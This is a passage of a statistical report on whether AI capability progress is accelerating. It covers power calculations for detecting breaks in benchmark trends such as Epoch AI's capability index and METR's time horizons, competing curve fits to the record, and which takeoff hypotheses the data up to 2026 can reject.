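The power formulas predict almost the same effect. For a recent break, the time needed to detect a given change is proportional to the noise to the power 2/3, so eight times the noise should multiply that time by 8^(2/3), or 4.

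Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The difference is modest because the test focuses on the frontier, where the accelerating models soon set all the records.

In the simulations, an eightfold acceleration took almost as long to find as a doubling. The formulas predict that it should take only about a quarter as long, because it adds seven times the old rate, whereas a doubling adds it once. One possible reason for the difference is that when progress accelerates this much, models soon outgrow the benchmarks, so the simulation discards many of their scores. Another is that some of the quick detections of a doubling were luck, since a test that often reports an acceleration when there is none will sometimes report a real one by chance, before it has had much effect.

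### Two to three months in a much denser record

The table below shows how long a stricter test would need to detect a doubling with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. The figures are this report's own calculations from the earlier formulas, which assume independent errors and use the higher critical value for an unknown break date.

| Record | Date of the change known | Date chosen from the data |
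|---|---|---|
| Simulated: 60 models a year, noise of 1.2 points, base rate of 8 points a year | 2.5 months | 3 months |
| Earlier example: 10 models a year, noise of 1 point, base rate of 15 points a year | 3 months | 4 months |
| Similar to the real frontier series: 7 record dates a year, noise of 1.6 points, base rate of 14 points a year | 5 months | 7 months |

On the simulated data, even the strict test would need only about three months to detect the acceleration, mainly because the simulation has 60 models a year, all close to the frontier. It leaves out the small and cheap models that companies also release. About eleven of the simulated models a year would set records before the break and nineteen after it. Using only those would change the result little, because records scatter less around their trend than models in general do. The real series has about seven record dates a year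 and noisier scores, so the same test would need about seven months.

The lenient rule detects the acceleration at most about a month sooner on the simulated data, and it produces many more false positives. It compares the two slopes without accounting for their uncertainty, which is very large for the second slope just after a break. Suppose there is no acceleration, the noise is at its baseline and the analyst tests a single fixed date. If that date is one month before the end of the simulated record, the second slope is at least twice the first about 23% of the time. The rate falls to 2% at two months and almost zero at three. With four times the noise, the rate is still about 18% at three months.

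The program can choose among many dates, including late ones, which raises all these percentages. Late break dates and noisy settings therefore probably produced most of the false positives. Ho and colleagues report that the false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the observation window. They refer readers to the appendix, but it doesn't break down the rate.

A fixed threshold for the ratio also makes some real accelerations hard to confirm. If the threshold is 2 and the rate of progress has exactly doubled, the estimated ratio will fall below 2 about half the time. A longer record would reduce false positives but would not raise the chance of detecting an exact doubling much above 50%.

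### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that one record in ten contains a real acceleration and that the test detects 90% of these accelerations. The 90% is an assumption, since the paper reports detection times instead of a detection rate. Out of 1,000 records, 100 contain an acceleration, and 90 of those trigger an alarm. If the false positive rate is 38%, 342 of the other 900 records also trigger one. That makes 432 alarms, of which 90 are real, so an alarm has about a 21% chance of being real.

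| False positive rate | Chance of an acceleration after an alarm | Chance of an acceleration if there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 14% | 42% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 54% | 16% | 2.4% |

An alarm at the average false positive rate is weak evidence, raising the chance of an acceleration from 10% to 21%, or from 50% to about 70%. Under these assumptions, the absence of an alarm is more informative because it lowers the chance from 10% to below 2%. But this depends on the test's high power. If the test detects only half of the real accelerations, as it might with an exact doubling and a threshold of 2, neither result changes the initial 10% much. The chance becomes 13% after an alarm and 8% without one.

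A second alarm a month later adds little evidence if it comes from the same series, since both tests use nearly the same scores. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence, which is sensible if investigating takes little effort. Automatically responding to every alarm, for example by pausing a training run, would be a mistake about four times in five at the average rate.

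### What the simulation leaves out

The errors in the simulation are independent and follow a bell curve. To justify the bell curve, Ho and colleagues examined how far real scores differ from their fit. One test found no conflict with a bell curve, but three others rejected it. Independence matters more here, and none of these tests checks for it. The simulation doesn't represent companies, so its false positive rate doesn't account for errors shared by models from the same company.

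The simulated benchmarks also stay unrealistically hard for the models. Their difficulty is half a unit above the models' level when the rate of progress doubles from 0.35 units a year, and the models gain only 0.09 extra units over the next three months. In the real record, the newest models may already be near the top of the scale when progress accelerates. When Anthropic placed its own models and benchmarks on one scale for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's capabilities and risks), most of the benchmarks were easier than the model's level, which made the estimate for that model uncertain.

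In the simulations, every model's scores are also available on the day it is released. In practice, evaluators need time to run the benchmarks, and an index based on the first few scores may change as more come in.

Finally, the simulated acceleration is sudden. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real accelerations might be more continuous and would then need different methods. A gradual acceleration that eventually doubles the rate has a smaller effect in its first few months than a sudden doubling, so detecting it would take longer than two to three months.

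### A ratio of 1.95 in the real record

Ho and colleagues also applied the test to the real scores, which ran up to November 2025. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 afterwards. The ratio of 1.95 is just under their threshold of 2, so the test did not detect an acceleration. The main text dates the break to April 2024, but the chart's caption dates it to March.

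The ratio fell short of the threshold by only 0.05, which means little because the uncertainty in the ratio is far larger. In Epoch AI's later resampling of the ECI, for example, the middle 90% of results ran from 1.3 to 3.1. With a threshold of 1.9, the same data would have counted as a detection.

The 38% also does not apply directly to this result, because noise is most likely to cause a false positive when the break is very recent, and this break was about 19 months old when the data ended. A better check would be to simulate records with no acceleration, correlated errors and as few frontier models as the real one, and count how often a ratio of 1.95 appears with a break that old.

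The estimated date is another reason for caution. Ho and colleagues note that it falls several months before reasoning models appeared. The program joins its two segments at the break, so it can't represent a sudden jump. If capability jumped in late 2024, the best-fitting break could come months earlier, followed by a segment steep enough to reach the new level. The ratio would then mix a one-time gain with any lasting change in the rate.

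Ho and colleagues point out that METR's time horizons appear to speed up at a similar time, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75. This is only partial confirmation because many of the same models appear in both series.

### The same rule inside an AI company

In April 2026, Anthropic applied a similar rule to its own models. It built a private version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and fitted two straight segments to the models that had advanced its own frontier. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the break, rather than estimating the break from the data. The slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3.

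That range is wide because there is so little data after the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's scores, reports that with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, which is the ratio of 1.86. If the break is at the last model before Mythos Preview, the second slope depends almost entirely on one new score. The two models came out about two months apart, so an error of 2 points in that score changes the slope by 12 points a year. Anthropic's intervals for its later models imply errors of about that size.

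Besides reporting a ratio, Anthropic made two useful checks. First, it removed groups of benchmarks and models and repeated the fit. It describes the ratio as relatively stable in these tests, but also says the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. Second, it ran a walk-forward analysis, refitting the index at each past release date using only the data available then. If many earlier models had also looked like a break at the time, the latest apparent break would be weak evidence of acceleration. This check can reveal false positives in the real record, but a company with so few frontier models can't use it to measure a low false positive rate precisely.

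The company then investigated the cause, as Ho and colleagues recommend. It interviewed staff and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. Because the research was sensitive, the company published little of this evidence, but it gave external reviewers more detail.

Later results show how the frontier rule works as new models are added. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points, or about five months of progress, above the older trend of 13.6 points a year, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in a discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 point above the trend. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was also on the trend but that Opus 5 was above it, at about the level of the later Mythos 5. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and did not interpret Opus 5 as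 a further change of slope.

None of the three Opus models changed the slope ratio, because Anthropic didn't count them as frontier models. It is reasonable to exclude a model that was never meant to beat the best one, but this rule means that a single high score can strengthen an alarm, while several models released on the old trend can leave it unchanged. To find out whether the change lasted, an analyst needs more models of the same class as Mythos Preview, or a fit that allows different classes to have different levels.

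### Stricter rules and gradual acceleration

The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* uses a stricter rule than a slope ratio. It compares a straight line with a broken one by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. To check whether the result depends on a few models, it repeats the comparison a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the data, and counts how often the broken line has the better BIC. The subsets overlap heavily, so these repeated results are not independent.

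BIC alone is also too lenient when the data choose the break date. With 17 records and a penalty for both the new slope and the break date, BIC selects the broken line if the change in slope is about 2.3 standard errors from zero. In the temperature record, the threshold for a break date chosen by search was 3.11. A sequential test would need a still higher threshold, which should be set by simulating the whole routine of adding a model, refitting the index and testing again.

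*Jolting Technologies* (2025) uses artificial data to test algorithms for detecting gradual acceleration. The data represent AI agents that follow exponential, logistic and "jolting" paths, the last of which accelerate faster than an exponential. The paper suggests that future work use artificial data with realistic resource limits.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives a mathematical limit for one kind of gradual acceleration. In its model, research improvements arrive one at a time after random waits, and each multiplies capability by the same factor. The average wait stays the same if progress is steady, but with feedback, each improvement raises the arrival rate by a fixed percentage. An observer records the first n waits and then decides once whether progress is steady or has feedback.

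Let ℓ be the increase in the natural logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement. If the observer knows both ℓ and the starting rate, keeping each kind of error to 5% takes about

n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

improvements when ℓ is small. The power of 2/3 comes from how the evidence builds up. After k improvements, the logarithm of the rate differs from the steady case by kℓ, and that wait contributes evidence in proportion to k²ℓ². The total over n waits is proportional to n³ℓ². It has to reach a fixed amount, so n is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3).

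Li and colleagues illustrate the formula with feedback that makes the arrival rate proportional to capability to the power 0.39. If every improvement raises capability by 1%, the observer needs about 130 improvements, and about 60% of the expected time to the mathematical explosion then remains. With improvements of 10%, the observer needs about 30, and about a third of the time remains. If every improvement doubles capability, only 9% of the original expected time remains after nine improvements. The same feedback is therefore much harder to detect early if progress comes in a few large steps.

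This is a best case for the observer, who knows the starting rate and sees exactly when each improvement arrives. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that the test would need about 1.6 times as many improvements if the starting rate were unknown. A model release bundles many improvements under one date, and no test on this coarser record can beat the limit for the full one. The limit also applies only to a single decision about an acceleration present from the start, not to repeated checks or an unknown starting date.

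## Competing curves fitted to the real record

The true growth curve behind real benchmark scores is unknown, so analysts fit several curves to the same scores and compare how well each describes or predicts them. Four analyses from early 2026 did this with largely the same AI models and reached different conclusions. One found an acceleration. Another found that the data couldn't distinguish steady exponential growth from something faster, and a third found that growth might already be levelling off. The fourth found an exponential trend that looks steeper when the fit starts at a later date. Most of the disagreement comes from which curves the analysts allowed and how they measured error. Calculations in this section are this report's own unless attributed to a source.

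### A straight line and seven rivals

The comparison Epoch AI published in April 2026 covers four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the WeirdML index, and a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several problem sets, including FrontierMath and mock versions of a school competition.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest is a single straight line. The "reasoning split" fits one line to reasoning models and a separate line to the rest, so both the level and the slope can change. The third curve is a line that may bend once, if the BIC favours a bend. The other five bend upward smoothly: a line with a logarithmic term added, a parabola, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. Because METR's series is already in logarithms, an exponential curve fitted to it means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

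Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation, a stricter test than fit to past data. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured the error in the curve's predictions of later scores, then added one more release to the early part and repeated the process. The first cutoff was June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for the time horizon. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff, a period Epoch AI chose beforehand.

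The single straight line was not the best fit for the ECI, the time horizon or the mathematics index. The reasoning split fitted best across the three measures, with a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived and then a slope two to three times as steep as before. But on each measure several of the smoothly accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI concludes that it can't give a precise growth rate.

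A near-tie among the accelerating curves is to be expected with six-month forecasts. Take the earlier example of 24 models over 2.4 years, and suppose that midway through the record the index is rising by 15 points a year with a quadratic coefficient of 1.56. A parabola, an exponential and a hyperbola can all have that slope and curvature. The table shows how far each curve would rise above its mid-record level, along with the straight line that best fits the parabola over the 2.4 years.

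| Curve | Points gained six months after the last model | Points gained three years after the last model |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 26 | 64 |
| Parabola | 30 | 91 |
| Exponential | 31 | 101 |
| Hyperbola | 31 | 112 |

Half a year ahead, the straight line is almost 4 points too low, a little more than twice the typical noise of 1.6 points in a single ECI score. The other three curves lie within 1 point of each other and take years to separate clearly.

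Epoch AI's test also gives its hypothetical forecaster the benefit of hindsight. The list of curves dates from 2026, and nobody fitting trends in June 2024 would have known to give reasoning models a separate line. The forecasts also overlap heavily, because only 22 months passed between the first ECI cutoff and publication, so the ranking depends on fewer than four separate half-years.

Epoch AI also required the smooth curves to be straight or bend upward. In the earlier worked example, an unrestricted parabola fitted to the ECI records since April 2024 bent slightly downward. Under Epoch AI's restriction, the parabola fitted to the same data would have been a straight line. The comparison therefore shows that progress since late 2024 has been faster than a line through the whole record allows, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the rate has kept rising since then.

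The agreement among the three measures is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because they cover many of the same AI models and the ECI includes some of the problems in the mathematics index. They also mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Companies can train models intensively on such tasks, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

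WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this benchmark rewards something recent training has neglected. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. The other possible explanation is that WeirdML's record before reasoning models is short, which Epoch AI says limits the test's power.

Suppose a series has seven records a year, with one year of data before a known break and a year and a half after it. If the noise is 1.6 points, about the same as in the ECI, a rough calculation suggests that a test would reliably detect a change in slope only if it were at least 6 to 7 points a year. That is small enough to detect the difference of 8 points a year that Epoch AI reports between reasoning and non-reasoning models on the ECI. But a single benchmark is probably noisier than an index made from dozens, and with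 twice the noise the threshold would be about 13 points a year. The WeirdML result is therefore weak evidence against an acceleration as large as the ECI's, and hardly any evidence against a smaller one.

### Four trajectories and a horizon of 125 years

Epoch AI took METR's horizons as given and fitted curves to them. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, used the results on individual tasks instead. A single Bayesian fit estimates the difficulty of every task, the ability of every AI model and the path of ability over time. It allows tasks that take people equally long to differ in difficulty, and AI models released on the same day to differ in ability.

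Moss fitted four curves for ability over time: a straight line (which corresponds to exponential growth of the horizon), a parabola, a power law, and an S-shaped curve that levels off. The data ran from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. All four curves fitted about equally well. Their scores on a standard measure of how well a fit predicts left-out observations differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as a tie.

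The forecasts were much further apart. The table gives the average predicted date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with the 95% range in brackets.

| Path of ability | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
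| Parabola | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

Moss mentions a horizon of 125 years as a possible threshold for the fully automated programmer in the forecasts of a group called AI Futures. Reaching it from GPT-5.2's horizon of about 6 hours would take at least fifteen more doublings, while the record from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 contains fewer than seven. Moss also says that the ranges are too narrow, because the fit treats the human times as exact.

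The tie may be partly due to how Moss scored the curves. Analysts usually compute this kind of score by leaving out one result at a time, such as one AI model's attempts at one task. The model's results on the other tasks remain, and they largely determine its estimated ability whichever curve is assumed. A better test of the curves would leave out all the newest models and predict their results from those of older models, as Epoch AI did.

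A METR researcher raised a different objection. He expected some of Moss's curves to fit poorly in the early years of METR's data, which goes back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a straight line and a power law that bends up slightly would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data, and the gap between them shrank to about 3 points. But the longer record has a visible kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve follows well. Moss did not try a broken line, the kind of curve that did best in Epoch AI's comparison, because the fits took so long to run.

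Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The Bayesian analysis started with a prior, a range of dates considered plausible before seeing the data, and updating on the data barely changed it. Dates across that range fit the past data about equally well, so the data neither supported a singularity within the range nor ruled one out. A forecast from this curve would therefore reflect the analyst's initial opinion.

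METR's original paper reported that an exponential fits the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola does. However, METR's hyperbola describes the horizon itself, whereas Epoch AI's describes the horizon's logarithm. If the horizon is proportional to 1/(t₀ − t), the doubling time is always 0.69 times the time left until t₀. If the doubling time were seven months today, it would have been nearly five years when measured six years ago, and GPT-2's successors clearly improved faster than that. Epoch AI's hyperbola can stay close to an exponential for years before it bends, so the early data don't exclude it.

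Moss and METR's staff also disagreed about horizons at 80% reliability. Moss argued that METR's figures are about ten times too high for a randomly chosen task. The METR researcher answered that METR's method already comes close to the definition Moss prefers, and a statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model that gave 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's. The choice of definition affects the forecasts less than the choice of curve. On Moss's figures, defining the horizon by a random task instead of a task of average difficulty delays the 125-year horizon by 10 months on the parabola and 20 months on the straight line. Switching from the parabola to the straight line delays it by about three years or more under either definition.

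The AI Futures forecasts are similarly sensitive to a parameter that sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the horizon becomes. According to a lead researcher on the time-horizon paper, writing for METR, changing this parameter can move the forecast arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on it. He accepts that there is a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, since a system that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. That argument rests on how the horizon is defined, and it doesn't establish when this faster growth should begin.

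### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data. They fitted a sigmoid to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential, is steepest at its inflection point and then flattens towards a plateau. The fitted curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, about eight months before they published in February 2026.

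The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27.4, compared with 339.9 for METR's exponential. These correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues point out that the comparison is unfair, because they chose their sigmoid to minimise the error in minutes, whereas METR chose its exponential to minimise the error in the logarithm of the horizon.

The difference is large because the horizons range from seconds to hours. A curve that is 20% too low has a squared error of about 1,200 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes on METR's original task set, but about 1 for GPT-4, whose horizon was 5.4 minutes. If a curve missed all 15 horizons by the same percentage, the four newest models (o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) would account for more than 80% of the total squared error. On a logarithmic scale, they would account for 4/15 of it, or 27%.

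A curve fitted to horizons measured in minutes is therefore mostly fitted to about seven months of releases, and its error can be low even if it is badly wrong about earlier years. A sigmoid that has the reported inflection date and passes near the 2025 horizons gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute. That is wrong by more than three doublings, but it adds less than 2 to the mean squared error of 27.4. The low error shows that the sigmoid fits the 2025 horizons well in minutes, but it is not evidence that the sigmoid describes 2019 to 2025 better than an exponential does.

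The right scale depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how many minutes of work the next model can take over may reasonably care about errors in minutes. But the question here is whether the growth rate has changed, so a doubling from 5 to 10 minutes needs to count as much as one from 90 to 180.

The fitted curve also predicts a plateau of about 200 minutes. A sigmoid reaches half its plateau at the inflection, which is in early June 2025 for this curve. METR's horizons were 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the curve was at about 100 minutes at the inflection. METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, with a horizon of 289 minutes, but that estimate alone was too uncertain to refute the plateau because its 95% interval started at 110 minutes.

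METR's later measurements went much higher, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview. They come from the larger task set, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If it raised the plateau by as much, the plateau would be a little over 5 hours. The 95% intervals for both models start above that, at 5.3 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.5 for Mythos Preview. Excluding the tasks that METR has published, METR (2026) puts Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 11 minutes, also above the plateau. The task set is too easy to show how far beyond 5 hours the best models had come by May 2026, but it does show that they had passed it, so the particular plateau implied by the June 2025 inflection was wrong.

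A higher plateau could still be right. Far below its plateau, a sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential, and doubling the plateau while moving the inflection later by one doubling time hardly changes this early part of the curve. Small differences in the data can therefore lead to very different plateaus, which is METR's reason for not fitting such curves. If the true plateau were 100 hours, the sigmoid at a horizon of 12 hours would be only 12% below the exponential. That gap is less than a fifth of a doubling, whereas the interval for Opus 4.6 is 3.5 doublings wide.

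Ge and colleagues offer a second argument that doesn't depend on the single sigmoid. They suppose that a model's horizon is the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. They prove that when several such technologies arrive at regular intervals, the product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as the technologies mature, and levels off after the last one does. When they fit the two sigmoids to METR's data, the base model's inflection point falls in November 2024 and reasoning's in June 2026.

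The forecast levels off at the end because it assumes that nothing comes after reasoning. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and present the forecast as a plausible alternative rather than a refutation of METR. Their formula is useful mainly because it shows how several flattening curves can add up to a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart. A straight line in the past therefore doesn't guarantee the next breakthrough.

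The two-part forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. By that time METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models well, so the chart that inspired the forecast was hardly useful for testing it. The ECI, which had not saturated, showed no sign of a plateau up to GPT-6 Astra's record in September 2026.

### Three windows on one record

METR reports three doubling times for the horizon on its larger task set. The horizon doubled every 196 days in the fit that starts in 2019, every 131 days in the fit that starts in 2023 and every 89 days in the fit that starts in 2024. These figures suggest that growth keeps getting faster, but they come from overlapping data. All three fits end with the same models, so each longer window contains the shorter ones.

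Two invented series show how a single event can produce such a sequence. In both, models appear at even intervals from the start of 2019 to the end of 2025. In the first, the horizon doubles every eight months until January 2024 and every three months after that. In the second, it doubles every seven months throughout, except for a fourfold jump in September 2024. The table gives the doubling times, in days, from straight-line fits to the logarithm of the horizon.

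| Start of the window | METR's estimate | One change of slope, January 2024 | One jump, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 183 | 185 |
| 2023 | 131 | 109 | 135 |
| 2024 | 89 | 91 | 119 |

The growth rate is constant for the last two years of the first series, and constant except on one day in the second. In both, the estimated doubling time still falls as the window shortens, because a shorter window gives more weight to the change. METR's three numbers are therefore evidence that horizons rose faster after 2023 than before, but they don't show that the growth rate was still rising in 2025.

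Comparing separate periods is more informative. On the larger task set, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The doubling time was about 80 days over the first nine months and 113 days over the next nine. This apparent slowdown could easily be noise, because each horizon is uncertain by roughly a factor of two in either direction. During the first period, the horizon also rose through the 2-to-30-minute range, where, according to Nguyen and Fithian, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI.

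METR's published intervals leave out part of the uncertainty. For the window from 2023, the interval is 107 to 161 days. METR calculates it by resampling tasks and runs, so it reflects how much the estimate might change with different tasks, but not how much it might change if companies had released a different handful of record-setting models. METR gives no interval for the window from 2024, which attracts the most attention.

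The choice of tasks also matters considerably. On the original task set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023, with a range of 129 to 211, and 109 days since 2024. Switching to the larger set shortened both by about a fifth. It lowered the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the fitted trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably reflect a slightly different trend because their mix of difficulty is slightly different.

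Opus 4.6 then seemed to continue the acceleration, with twice the horizon of GPT-5.2 after only two months. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thinks this score did much to create the impression that progress was speeding up in early 2026. He quotes David Rein of METR, who said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% reliability, well within the uncertainty, and on the trend or slightly below it at 80%. An acceleration that appears at one reliability level and vanishes at another may come from the shape of the fitted success curve.

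### Fit, forecasts and causes

A curve's fit to past data is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence in these analyses. With 15 or 20 frontier models, an analyst can nearly always find several curves that fit the data closely, and their ranking can change with the scale, as it did for the sigmoid.

Predictions made before the data arrived are harder to get right by accident. The seven-month doubling time that METR published in March 2025 implies 2.4-fold growth in nine months, but the researcher writing for METR reports that horizons grew about sixfold over the following nine months. A four-month doubling time, close to the newer estimates, would have given 4.8-fold growth. The reported growth favours the faster trend, though not conclusively, because it depends on Opus 4.5, and the lower end of that model's interval is compatible with the old trend. The prediction of a 200-minute plateau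 proved wrong within months. GPT-6 Astra's score fell inside the range predicted by Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, but a moderately accelerating curve would have passed that test too.

A curve can predict well without showing why progress has the pace it does. In the reasoning split, for example, the line that starts with the first reasoning models captures the combined effect of several changes. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, companies began using more computing power to run models, used more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers) and taught models to reason at length. All of these changes could have happened without AI speeding up AI research.

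Evidence on causes has to come from inside the companies, and the main example, METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic, also includes a curve fit. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval excludes a constant rate, which fits to the public series have not ruled out for the same period. The interval would be too narrow if METR chose October 2025 because the data seemed to bend there. Infobae reports that METR also cautions that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison.

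The study is more informative about the causes of the acceleration, which the curve can't show. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, which removes one of the main alternatives to AI's contribution. METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI but, in a passage quoted by thezvi, said that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If so, the curve bent before AI's contribution became large, and an analyst who dated the feedback from the bend would date it too early. METR gave little weight to the staff's own estimates that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* also reports METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

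The mechanism behind a bend also affects what it implies for the future. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. The outcome depends on the generation time, the length of one round of the feedback loop. Suppose each generation of AI multiplies capability by a larger factor than the last. If every round takes at least six months, capability grows faster than any exponential but is still finite on every date. If the rounds take twelve months, then six, then three and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. Early on, the two cases can produce similar curves. The paper argues that, outside the simplest equations, returns over a finite period can't show whether a process will explode, and recommends that researchers measure generation times directly.

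## Which takeoff hypotheses the record to 2026 can reject

"Takeoff" usually means a period in which AI systems speed up their own development enough to transform what AI can do within a few years or less. People disagree about whether one has begun, and six hypotheses cover most of the positions. Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless attributed to a source. Most use the 17 dates on which a model set a new ECI record, from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. They assume noise of 1.4 points, roughly how far the records scatter around a smooth curve. Astra's score comes from a later edition of the index, whose scale may differ slightly.

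### One constant rate since 2023

GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Astra scored 167 three and a half years later. If AI had improved at a constant rate, the record would have been about 139 in April 2024. GPT-4 Turbo set the record that month with about 128, and the 11-point gap is far too large to be noise. Even if GPT-4's first score was high by chance and its true level was 122, a constant rate would still predict a score 8 points too high. Fitting a line to all the records would spread the error over more models but could not remove it.

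Epoch AI reached the same conclusion for three of its four measures by comparing forecasts. We can therefore reject a constant rate since 2023, unless the bend came from uneven scales, as Lewis suspects it did for both the ECI and the time horizon.

From April 2024 onwards, a constant rate fits the records about as well as a curve does, so the rate may no longer be rising.

### Feedback as the cause of the 2024 speed-up

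We can't determine from the shape of the curve whether AI feedback caused the change in 2024, but we can estimate how much AI would have had to help. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If a proportional gain in efficiency raises the ECI as much as the same gain in compute, compute adds about 10 points a year and better algorithms add about 7. The total of 17 is slightly above the observed rate.

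In 2024, the rate of progress rose from roughly 8 points a year to 15. For AI to have caused this increase, the models of early 2024 would have had to double the pace of algorithmic progress. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic released Claude Code, which lets a model write and run code by itself, only in February 2025. At that time, as Cunningham and colleagues note, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down.

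The arrival of reasoning models, and the changes in training and computing that came with them, fit the timing of the 2024 change much better than AI feedback does. It is very unlikely that AI caused the change by speeding up research. The case against feedback is weaker if "feedback" includes every use of AI in development, since companies already had models write and grade training data.

### A doubling in January or July 2026

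Suppose progress doubled in January 2026. About five of the 17 records came after that date. If the date is fixed in advance, the minimum detectable change is about 7 points a year. Correlated errors raise it to about 9, or to 12 with the harsher correction meant for long series. A doubling would add 14 or 15 points a year, so a test should detect it. A 25% increase would add less than 4, and a test would probably miss it.

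The full series shows no doubling in the rate of improvement. The record rose by about 17 points a year from June 2024 to December 2025 and by about 15 a year over the next six months. Astra then scored within the range that the older trend predicted. Even if we allow for correlated errors, these data are hard to reconcile with the rate increasing by more than about 8 points a year.

The result is less clear if the series starts with o1 in December 2024. This leaves out the jump of late 2024, so the old rate is only about 12 points a year, and a doubling would add another 12. The best estimate of the increase is about 6 points a year, with an upper limit of roughly 10 to 13, depending on the assumed noise. We can therefore reject a doubling only if the jump belongs in the baseline. With either start date, the rate could still have risen by a quarter or even a half.

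A doubling in July 2026 is too recent to reject. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models gave 165.3 for early September, and a doubling would have raised that by 2.5 points to 167.8. Astra's 167 is closer to 167.8, but the 90% interval around the line easily includes both. With about seven record dates a year, a doubling takes five to seven months to detect, so this one would become detectable between December 2026 and February 2027.

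### A slope that diverges after 2030

A hyperbolic rise could already be under way without visible curvature. With these 17 records, a test has an even chance of detecting a quadratic coefficient of about 1.4. That much curvature leads to a divergence in late 2030 under the feedback law from the earlier power calculations, given a slope of 15 points a year in mid-2025. A test would probably miss the curvature of a rise that diverges later. For the hyperbola that Epoch AI fitted, the corresponding date is about 2036.

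The sign of the fitted curvature depends on the start date, so the curvature doesn't determine which takeoff hypotheses to reject. Under the feedback law, the fit starting in April 2024 rules out a divergence before the late 2030s, but only if the jump of late 2024 was part of the same smooth process. If the jump was a separate event, including it in the fit masks any later upward curvature. The fit starting with o1 would put the divergence between early 2027 and early 2031.

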